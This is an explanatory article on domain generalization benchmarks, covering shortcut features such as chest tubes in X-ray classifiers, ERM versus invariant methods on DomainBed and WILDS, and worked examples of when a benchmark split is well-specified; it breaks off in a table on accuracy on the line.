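# When the best in-distribution classifier is not the best out-of-distribution one: well-specified and misspecified domain generalization benchmarks

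## What is a domain generalization benchmark supposed to test?

Domain generalization is a branch of machine learning that tries to build models that work on data from sources not included in training. A company might train an image classifier on X-rays from four hospitals and then sell it to a fifth, where the scanners, patients and staff habits are different. Researchers call each source a domain. A domain generalization benchmark consists of labelled data sorted by domain and a rule specifying which domains can be used for training and which are reserved for testing.

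A score on a domain generalization benchmark is a model's accuracy on one new domain. Researchers often also take a good score as a sign that the model has learned what it should have, rather than something that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether the commonly used benchmarks support that inference, in large part because of an odd result from 2020.

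### The chest tube

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, a radiologist looks for the thin line of the lung's edge, separated from the ribs. A common treatment is to insert a chest tube, or drain. The tube is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and it is much easier to see than the edge of a lung.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in images without a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every positive test image as "tube" or "no tube" and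 calculated the AUC for each group. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is a coin flip, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the positive test images had a tube, the overall AUC mostly reflects performance on patients who had already been treated, although a missed diagnosis can be fatal for those who had not.

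The gap alone does not quite prove that the network relied on tubes, because untreated collapses might be smaller and harder to see. To account for this, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, sorted 3,062 X-rays by both the size of the collapse and the presence of a tube. At a given size, AUC went up when the diseased images had tubes and down when the healthy ones did. In some subgroups, tubes could leave established algorithms trained on public data unable to distinguish diseased images from healthy ones.

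In this example, the lung's edge is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across the domains considered. The tube is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change between domains. On a ward full of treated patients, the tube is an excellent predictor, even for new images from that ward. Those images are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same distribution as the training data. Images from an emergency room, where nobody has inserted a tube yet, are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, such as pen marks beside skin lesions, and notes that performance looks high as long as the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

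Ordinary training gives a model no reason to prefer the lung to the tube. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and choose the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

ERM will use the tube if doing so lowers the average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy example of two classifiers. The first errs on 30% of examples in every domain. The second makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of examples in the other half. The second classifier's average error is 25%, so ERM picks it, even though it does no better than chance in half of the domains where someone might use it.

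Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers often also report worst-group accuracy. They divide the data by label and spurious feature (diseased with a tube, diseased without, healthy with, healthy without) and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A classifier that looked only at tubes would score zero on collapsed lungs without a tube, whatever its average. Using this measure requires knowing which groups to check. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the clinically important failures do not always match the metadata developers have.

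Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the diseased patients had a tube and 75% of the healthy ones did not. The network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where tube and disease were both present or both absent. Where only one was present, the AUC was 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the network mostly ranked healthy patients with tubes above sick patients without them. The test sets were small, but a difference this large can be detected with a small sample.

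### Holding out a domain

A benchmark's users usually train a model on all domains but one and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain. They repeat this with each domain held out in turn, then average the accuracies. Each choice of which domains count as ID and which as OOD is a split. They hope that testing on a held-out domain will expose a model that relies on spurious features, much as testing in the emergency room would expose the tube detector.

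Two benchmark suites dominate this work. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced one of them, DomainBed, which collects seven image datasets. In PACS, for example, the domains are photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are the locations of wildlife cameras. Two of the seven datasets are artificial variations on handwritten digits.

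*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has ten datasets meant to reflect shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different years, and code from different repositories. Some of the datasets test on entirely new domains. Others test for what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, where every test domain also appears in training but the score depends on the domain where the model does worst.

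Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if a standard model did much worse OOD than ID. On the tumour slides, ERM's accuracy falls from 93.2% to 70.3% when the slides come from a new hospital. This kind of gap shows that the shift reduces accuracy, but not why. The test domain may be inherently harder, as when wheat grows more densely in one region and the heads are difficult to tell apart. Koh and colleagues controlled for this where they could by also training a model on a mixture that included test-domain data. Even so, a model can do worse on a new hospital's slides without relying on any spurious feature, because its training data did not include that hospital's stain.

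### The result of 2020

By 2020 there were dozens of training methods meant to outperform ERM on unseen domains. Most of them use the domain labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. If tubes indicate different things in different hospitals, they should fail that requirement and the lung's edge should pass it. CORAL pushes the model's internal features to have the same means and covariances in every domain, and Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever domain currently has the largest errors. If ERM relies on spurious features and these methods do not, they should outperform ERM on an unseen domain.

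Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then both at Facebook AI Research, tested this carefully. They ran ERM and eight specialized methods on all seven datasets, with the same network architectures and image augmentation for every method. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method for each hidden domain and ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They also insisted on specifying how to choose among the 20 candidates, which earlier papers had often left vague. One way is to use held-out data from the training domains, and another, which they named the oracle, is to use data from the test domain. They did not consider the oracle valid for benchmarking, since the test domain is unavailable in real use, but it gives an idea of how a method might perform with better tuning.

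When tuned on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and the other eight methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published averages on four datasets, and ERM beat them on all four. They attribute this to a bigger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. The table shows the OOD accuracies, in percent, that they report for ERM and the three methods described above. ColoredMNIST contains digits coloured so that colour predicts the label in some domains and the opposite label in another.

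| Method | Seven-dataset average, training-domain tuning | Seven-dataset average, oracle | ColoredMNIST, training-domain tuning | ColoredMNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

The exception is the last column, the one dataset with a known spurious feature that reverses. There IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points, but only when tuned with the oracle. Held-out data from the training domains has the same colours as the training data, so tuning on it selects the candidate that best exploits colour, and IRM's advantage disappears.

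### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A slightly weaker form of the finding has held up. When one team tests all the methods under the same conditions, no specialized training objective reliably beats ERM, although some beat it by several points on particular tasks.

The largest of these comparisons is about recognizing what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments comparing ERM with twelve other training objectives, none of which did significantly better overall. The closest to doing so, a refined recipe for ERM, was 0.8 points ahead when the test data came from a new dataset. Larger gains appeared only when Napoli and Borin combined that recipe with changes to the network's architecture (2.9 points) or with both those changes and pretraining on unlabelled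 data (4.9 points).

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that mix video, sound, text or vibration signals. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. The best method beat ERM by only 1 point on their sentiment data (66.6% against 65.6%), but by 8.3 points on their motor-fault data (78.2% against 69.9%), which is harder to call marginal. But the best method differed between tasks. The one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

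Papers that introduce a new method report more favorable results. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports improving on ERM from 47.8% to 53.7% on Terra Incognita and from 44.0% to 47.5% on DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles. These gains are substantial, but they may not hold when other researchers rerun the experiments. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published Terra Incognita figures of 56.4% for IB-ERM and 46.1% for plain ERM, but its own runs of the two methods gave 50.3% and 49.0%. In its runs on OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, ERM scored higher than IB-ERM.

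New methods do not always beat ERM, even in the papers that propose them. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), the proposed method scores 0.8 to 3.0 points lower than ERM on each of the four datasets tested, though four datasets are too few to establish the difference.

Results also depend on the starting network. Nearly all of these models start from a backbone, a network that has already learned general visual features from other data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four points with the backbone frozen. When the backbone was trained too, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%, on a single hidden domain with little room to improve. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the margins of earlier leading methods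 often disappear or turn negative on strong backbones, though its own method keeps a lead. In the results that *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) collects for four DomainBed datasets, the best specialized method on the older ResNet-50 backbone averages 61.9%, the same as ERM on a newer backbone.

### Why ERM might be hard to beat

Perhaps the methods do not work. They have to infer which features are stable from a handful of training domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method relies on a different untestable assumption about what stays the same. Yet specialized methods do beat ERM on some tests that clearly contain the harm. On the WILDS dataset of online comments, where classifiers wrongly associate mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to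 70.0%, though it failed to beat ERM on the other nine datasets. On the chest X-rays, Kina and Petersen recalibrated the ERM network separately for patients with and without a tube, and its AUC on the disagreeing images rose from 0.226 to 0.73. Its AUC on the agreeing images fell from 0.995 to 0.73, as expected when a classifier stops using a shortcut. In both cases, however, the method had labels for the spurious feature. Identifying that feature from domain labels alone is harder, and the methods may still fail at it.

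Another possible explanation is that spurious features do little harm in practice. Across many benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, so one could conclude that a better model will also be more robust. The chest tube example offers some support. Seah et al. (2021, *BMJ Open*) tested a comprehensively trained network for pneumothorax and found that it did no worse in any subgroup they examined than on the whole test set. Models can therefore avoid the shortcut, but they don't do so by default. Kina and Petersen (2026) found it again in classifiers built on large pretrained medical image models.

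Another possible explanation for ERM's good results is that the test domains do not penalize reliance on spurious correlations. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo take this view, and Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates it with the chest tube example. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test domain, and well-specified if such a model does worse there than one that uses only core features. Good results on a misspecified benchmark are therefore no evidence that ERM ignores chest tubes. A benchmark average would look the same whether harmful spurious features are rare in the world or only rare in the benchmark.

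Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that in every DomainBed dataset except ColoredMNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how image and label relate. A cartoon of a dog looks different from a photo of one, but it need not contain a feature that indicates "dog" in photos and "horse" in cartoons. Even ColoredMNIST exposes the problem only if it includes the right domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a fourth domain whose colours follow the majority pattern leaves accuracy on the reversed domain far below the rest, while adding one whose colours are also reversed brings worst and typical accuracy close together.

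Averaging over datasets can hide the one informative result. With oracle model selection, IRM leads by 11.7 points on ColoredMNIST. This adds 1.7 points to its average over seven datasets, but its losses on PACS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet cancel nearly all of that gain.

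## When does the best in-distribution classifier lose to the invariant one?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, precisely define a well-specified benchmark by comparing two ideal classifiers. The ID-optimal classifier is the most accurate one on the ID distribution and can use every feature. The invariant classifier is the best one that uses only core features. For the X-rays, the ID-optimal classifier would use both the tube and the lung's edge, and the invariant classifier only the edge.

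### The definition

Write $\text{acc}_{ID}(f)$ and $\text{acc}_{OOD}(f)$ for the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the two distributions, $f_{ID}$ for the ID-optimal classifier and $f_{inv}$ for the invariant one. A split is well-specified if

$$\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{ID}) < \text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{inv})$$

and misspecified otherwise. A tie counts as misspecified, because a test on which both classifiers get the same score cannot tell them apart.

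On ID data, $f_{ID}$ never does worse than $f_{inv}$, because it is the best ID classifier in a set that includes $f_{inv}$. So on a well-specified split, $f_{inv}$ does worse than $f_{ID}$ or ties with it on ID data, but does better on OOD data. It also matters that $f_{inv}$ is defined as the best invariant predictor, because a poor one would be easy to beat. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that a predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant but predicts badly.

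"Misspecified" has a different meaning in statistics, where a model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters can reproduce the distribution behind the data, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. A better model fixes that problem, but it can't fix a misspecified benchmark, where the fault is in the choice of domains. Even a perfect statistical model of the training data can be tested on a misspecified split.

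Stanford HAI describes misspecified settings as ideal for machine learning because ordinary training already works well there, so calling a split misspecified doesn't mean its data is bad. A hospital whose future patients resemble the test domain of a misspecified split should use the ID-optimal classifier.

### What the features have to contribute

Whether a split is well-specified depends on how the features relate to the label and to each other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a convenient formal version of the two kinds of feature. It divides each input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$ such that

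$$p_{train}(x^c \mid y) = p_{test}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{test}(x^s \mid y).$$

In the X-ray example, collapsed lungs look the same on the ward and in the emergency room, but the share with a tube beside them differs.

Salaudeen and colleagues also assume that both kinds of feature are informative about the label and that neither makes the other redundant. The ID-optimal classifier would not use a spurious feature that carried no information in training, and the invariant classifier would do no better than chance if the core feature were uninformative.

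A less obvious case is redundancy, where a feature predicts the label but adds nothing to the other features. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, give the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital. Severe illness makes patients return, and it also makes their first stay longer. Length of stay therefore predicts readmission, but it may add no information once severity is known. If so, a classifier given the severity does not need the length of stay, and it does not matter if another hospital discharges patients sooner. Salaudeen and Koyejo call this the easy case. Citing earlier work by others, they say that ERM already finds a classifier that works in every domain, at least when the features are bounded.

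In their hard cases, the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. Suppose the task is to predict the spread of a disease. Vaccination rates affect the spread, and mask-wearing is partly a response to it, so mask-wearing contains information about the outbreak that vaccination rates lack. An ID-optimal classifier will use that information, and can become less accurate if people elsewhere react differently.

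Even in the hard cases, the spurious feature has to change in the right way. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a workshop paper that contains an earlier version of the argument, requires that the correlation between the non-causal features and the label either reverse OOD or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. It presents this as one condition that identifies useful tests, while the abstract of the later conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* describes its conditions as necessary and sufficient. Both versions depend heavily on how much reduction is sufficient, which we can calculate exactly in two small examples.

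### ColoredMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Choose a colour code equal to the final label, then flip it with a probability that depends on the domain. The probability is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
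4. Colour the digit red or green according to the code.

Each training domain has 30,000 images and the test domain has 10,000. Shape, the core feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain because of the flips in step 2. Colour, the spurious feature, agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains (85% on average), but 10% of the time in the test domain.

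The ID-optimal classifier ignores shape and scores 85% by following colour. Colour depends only on the label, so the two features err independently once the label is fixed. In training, colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25 = 21.25\%$ of images, while shape is right and colour wrong in $0.75 \times 0.15 = 11.25\%$. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of the images where the two features disagree, so the best policy for those images is to follow colour. When the features agree, following either one gives the same answer.

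Let $q$ be the rate at which colour agrees with the label in the test domain. The ID-optimal classifier has OOD accuracy $q$. The invariant classifier has OOD accuracy 75%, which *Fishr* (2021) also gives for a model that ignores colour. The split is well-specified exactly when $q$ is below 75%.

The standard test domain, with $q$ at 10%, is far past the threshold. A drop in colour's agreement with the label from 85% to 70% would have been enough for the invariant classifier to win, even though colour would still match the label most of the time. At 80%, colour would be less reliable than in training, but the split would be misspecified because a model that uses only colour would still beat one that uses the digits.

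*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) tests a model at ten flip rates $q$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and takes its worst result. This is less arbitrary than testing at a single $q$. With the usual 25% label noise, one draw gives a well-specified split three times out of four. But the lowest $q$ among ten draws averages about 9%, so this test is almost always about as hard as the standard one.

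The training domains matter as much as the test domain. If colour's average agreement in training were 70%, the ID-optimal classifier would follow shape whenever colour and shape conflicted. It would then make the same decisions as the invariant classifier, so their accuracy would be equal on every test domain. Colour would still be informative, but it would affect only the classifier's confidence.

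This has a consequence for DomainBed, which holds out each domain in turn:

| Held-out domain (colour agreement) | Average colour agreement in training | ID-optimal classifier follows | Its OOD accuracy | Invariant classifier's OOD accuracy | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | colour | 10% | 75% | well-specified |
| 80% | 50% | shape | 75% | 75% | misspecified |
| 90% | 45% | shape | 75% | 75% | misspecified |

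Only one of the three splits is well-specified. The ID-optimal classifier averages 53.3% accuracy across them, close to the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM on ColoredMNIST. An ideal invariant classifier would average 75%, and IRM with oracle tuning reached 70.2%. The dataset therefore looked like DomainBed's one informative test because of a single held-out domain, and its reported average mixes that domain with two on which ideal versions of the methods would tie.

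The same arithmetic explains the sensitivity to added domains that Salaudeen and Koyejo reported in 2022. Adding a reversed domain at 10% to training domains at 90% and 80% lowers colour's average agreement with the label to 60%, below shape's 75%, so the ID-optimal classifier no longer follows colour.

The calculation does not depend on which feature is colour and which is shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats ColoredMNIST as an instance of an abstract two-bit problem, and also tests a flipped version in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the unstable one. The two versions are the same in the abstract problem, but in practice IRM's failures were more evident when colour was the stable feature. The definition depends only on what stays stable across the chosen domains, although people tend to think of shape as the "real" feature because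 they know what digits are.

### A reversal that does no harm

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant of ColoredMNIST that looks almost the same but behaves very differently. The variant colours digits at random and then filters them, instead of choosing the colour to match the label. In one training domain, it keeps a coloured digit with probability 90% if the colour matches the digit's class and 10% if not. The probabilities are 80% and 20% in the other training domain, and 10% and 90% in the test domain.

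Colour therefore agrees with the digit's class 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, as extreme a reversal as in the original. But the filter doesn't change the distribution of labels for any given image. Someone who can read the digit learns nothing more about the label from its colour, so colour is redundant, just as length of stay was. The best classifier in training is also the best in the test domain, and the split is misspecified despite the reversal.

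The correlation between colour and label is the same in both datasets, so a benchmark designer can't use it alone to predict whether the shift does harm. The designer also has to know whether colour helps predict the label when the shape is already known.

### When features come in degrees

In ColoredMNIST, the ID-optimal classifier uses one feature and ignores the other. Most real features vary by degree, and the best classifier combines them. The simplest model of this has two normally distributed features.

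Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In the training distribution, the core feature $C$ and the spurious feature $S$ are

$$C = aY + \varepsilon_C, \qquad S = bY + \varepsilon_S,$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ and $\varepsilon_S$ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. Since the noise has standard deviation 1, $a$ and $b$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of the two features. OOD, the core feature stays the same and the spurious one becomes

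$$S = mY + r\,\varepsilon_S.$$

Here $m$ is the new mean of the spurious feature for positive examples, measured in ID standard deviations of the feature's noise, and $r$ is the factor by which that noise grows. There is no shift when $m = b$ and $r = 1$, and the feature's correlation with the label reverses when $m$ is negative.

The ID-optimal classifier compares how probable the observed pair is under each label. For normal distributions, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

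$$\log\frac{p(C,S\mid Y=+1)}{p(C,S\mid Y=-1)} = 2(aC + bS),$$

so the classifier predicts $+1$ whenever $aC + bS$ is positive. It weights each feature by its signal-to-noise ratio. For a positive example from the training distribution, $aC + bS$ has mean $a^2 + b^2$ and variance $a^2 + b^2$. Its chance of being above zero is therefore

$$\text{acc}_{ID}(f_{ID}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right),$$

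where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the accuracy on negative examples is the same.

In the test domain the classifier keeps its old weights, but $aC + bS$ now has mean $a^2 + bm$ and variance $a^2 + b^2r^2$. The invariant classifier predicts from the sign of $C$ and has accuracy $\Phi(a)$ in both distributions. Because $\Phi$ is an increasing function, it is enough to compare what is inside the brackets. The split is well-specified when

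$$\frac{a^2+bm}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2r^2}} < a.$$

The table gives results for $a = b = 1$, where the two features are equally good in training. The ID-optimal classifier scores 92.1% ID. The invariant classifier scores 84.1% in both distributions.

| What happens to the spurious feature OOD | $m$ | $r$ | ID-optimal classifier's OOD accuracy | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | misspecified |
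| Loses half its signal | 0.5 | 1 | 85.6% | misspecified |
| Reaches the threshold | 0.414 | 1 | 84.1% | misspecified (tie) |
| Loses three quarters of its signal | 0.25 | 1 | 81.2% | well-specified |
| Becomes pure noise | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | well-specified |
| Reverses completely | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | well-specified |
| Keeps its signal, noise doubles | 1 | 2 | 81.4% | well-specified |

The ID-optimal classifier loses to the invariant one whenever the spurious correlation reverses or disappears, because the inequality holds for any positive $a$, $b$ and $r$ when $m$ is zero or negative. A weakened correlation may not be enough. At $m = 0.5$, the spurious feature has lost half its signal and the ID-optimal classifier's accuracy has dropped by 6.5 points, but switching to a perfect invariant classifier would lower OOD accuracy further.

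How much signal has to disappear depends on how strong the spurious feature was. If the noise does not change, solving the inequality for $m$ gives

$$\frac{m}{b} < \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+b^2/a^2}}.$$

The right-hand side is always below one half, so the spurious feature must lose more than half its signal before the invariant classifier does better. It must fall to 41% of its original strength when $b = a$, and to 24% when $b = 3a$. A stronger spurious feature has to lose a larger share because it starts further ahead of the core feature. If it starts three times as strong, it is still stronger after losing half its signal.

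The spurious feature also has to weaken more in the Gaussian example than in ColoredMNIST before the ID-optimal classifier loses to the invariant one. In ColoredMNIST, it was enough for colour's agreement with the label to fall from 85% to just under 75%. In the Gaussian example with $a = b = 1$, the accuracy of the spurious feature on its own has to fall from 84.1% in training to 66.1%. The fall has to be larger because the ID-optimal classifier still uses the core feature, and a weakened spurious feature continues to add some information to it. In ColoredMNIST, the ID-optimal classifier ignores shape, so its accuracy depends entirely on colour.

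### More noise, related noise and harder images

Extra noise can make a split well-specified even when the spurious feature loses no signal. Setting $m = b$ in the inequality gives $r^2 > 2 + b^2/a^2$. For $a = b$, the noise has to grow by a factor of more than $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). The classifier keeps the weight it gave the spurious feature in training, so the extra noise makes its predictions noisier.

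The spurious feature's OOD signal-to-noise ratio therefore does not by itself determine which classifier does better out of distribution. Halving the signal and doubling the noise both reduce that ratio from 1 to 0.5. But the ID-optimal classifier still beats the invariant one when the signal is halved, at 85.6%, and falls behind it when the noise is doubled, at 81.4%. The workshop paper's condition that the ratio be sufficiently reduced is correct, but no single ratio is low enough in every case.

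The claim that reversal is sufficient also depends on the two noise terms being independent. Suppose their correlation is 0.5, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The spurious feature is then only weakly informative about the label but more informative about the error in the core feature. The ID-optimal classifier therefore subtracts some of it, predicting from the sign of $0.9C - 0.3S$, and scores 85.5% ID, compared with 84.1% for the invariant classifier. If the spurious feature's mean then reverses from 0.2 to −0.2, the ID-optimal classifier's accuracy rises to 88.7% while the invariant classifier's stays the same, so using the spurious feature helps more after the reversal than before it.

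Salaudeen and Koyejo's hard cases exclude this example because the core and spurious features in those cases are independent given the label and domain. This independence holds by construction in ColoredMNIST, but it is harder to be sure of in photographs, where lighting, distance and camera quality affect both the animal and the background.

Real test domains can also make the core feature harder to read. Strictly speaking, this breaks the assumption that core features keep the same distribution for each label, but it is easy to add to the model. Let the core feature's signal OOD be $a'$ instead of $a$. The invariant classifier then scores $\Phi(a')$, and with $r = 1$ the split is well-specified when

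$$m < a'\,\frac{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a}{b}.$$

Suppose that $a = b = 1$ and that the images are blurry enough to halve both signals, so $a' = m = 0.5$. The ID-optimal classifier falls from 92.1% to 76.0%, exactly as it does in the table when the spurious feature becomes pure noise. The invariant classifier wins in the pure-noise case with 84.1%, but loses here with 69.1%. Only the pure-noise split is well-specified, so the ID-optimal classifier's accuracies before and after the shift are not enough to tell whether a split is well-specified.

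So the large drop in accuracy that WILDS required of its datasets cannot show that a split is well-specified.

### The worst case and the actual test

The theory behind invariant training can give the impression that invariant classifiers should win on new domains generally. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst risk (its expected loss) over a very large set of possible environments, including hypothetical ones:

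$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

A benchmark tests on one environment, or a few. The difference is considerable even in their own introductory example, which predicts a number instead of a class. In it, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_Y$ each have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and $N_2$ has variance 1. Since $X_2$ is a nearly clean copy of $Y$ in training, it is very tempting. Least squares on the pooled data, with equal amounts from each environment, gives

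$$\hat{Y} = 0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2,$$

whereas the invariant predictor is $\hat{Y} = X_1$.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the invariant predictor is the only one whose risk stays finite over all the environments they allow. One of those environments sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, which would ruin any predictor that gives $X_2$ some weight. But consider a milder test environment in which only $\sigma^2$ changes. The invariant predictor's mean squared error is then $\sigma^2$, and the pooled predictor's is

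$$0.0625^2\,\sigma^2 + 0.9375^2.$$

The pooled predictor loses to the invariant predictor only if $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.88. At $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the pooled predictor's error is 0.881 and the invariant predictor's is 0.5. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, the errors are 0.883 and 1, so the spurious feature still helps even though $\sigma^2$ is a tenth of its smallest value in training.

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves a related result for the best possible predictor, one trained with unlimited data. It can be nearly perfect on its training distribution and still fail on another distribution in the family under consideration, so more data from the same source will not always solve the problem. However, the proof only establishes that such a harmful distribution exists, and a benchmark's held-out domain may be a different one.

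Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A company that cannot predict where its X-ray classifier will be used has reason to care about the worst case. If it knows that the next hospital resembles the test domain, it has reason to prefer the classifier that scores higher there. The definition of a well-specified split covers only whether a model can score higher on a particular test domain by giving up its spurious features, so it does not settle which standard to use.

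### Ideal classifiers and trained networks

Both classifiers in the definition are idealized, and a trained network may match neither. For example, a network trained on limited data can rely on a spurious feature that the ID-optimal classifier would ignore.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a version of ColoredMNIST to compare ERM with an oracle network that is given the digits in grey and so cannot use colour. With 500 training images, the grey network scored 82.0% OOD and ERM scored 69.0%. With 2,000 images, they scored 93.0% and 90.0%. The gap fell from 13 points to 3 although the shift stayed the same, so much of the original gap came from having too few examples, which the definition does not account for.

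The discrepancy is largest when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* concentrates on tasks of this type, where the spurious feature predicts the label only imperfectly. The ID-optimal classifier can get every training-distribution example right from the core feature alone, so the spurious feature is redundant and the assumptions of Salaudeen and colleagues do not hold. Yet a real network may learn the spurious feature first because it is easier, and then do badly on a test domain where that feature's correlation with the label reverses. Such a test would be informative about networks as people train them, even though a comparison of ideal classifiers would show no difference.

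This is a limitation of the definition. It works best when the core features leave some uncertainty that the spurious features can reduce, as in many medical images, and less well when a careful observer could get every answer right without the spurious features.

The definition is also difficult to apply directly. On ColoredMNIST, a researcher can remove the colour, train a network on the grey digits and compare it with one trained on the coloured digits. On tissue slides or wildlife photographs, nobody has a list of the spurious features or a way to remove them, so the invariant classifier's accuracy is unknown. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore propose an indirect sign that needs only the accuracies of many trained models. On a well-specified split, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation across those models.

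## What does it show when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together?

ID and OOD accuracy often have a strong positive correlation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern and showed how widespread it is, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations.

For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first (ID) and on data from the second (OOD). They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, kernel machines and modern neural networks.

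Earlier theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be:

$$|\text{acc}_{ID}(f)-\text{acc}_{OOD}(f)| \le d,$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. Unless the distributions are very similar, this allows two models with the same ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies. On many pairs of datasets, Miller and colleagues found something much more regular. The points lay close to a straight line that was not the diagonal, so OOD accuracy differed from ID accuracy but was predictable from it.

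The table shows some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
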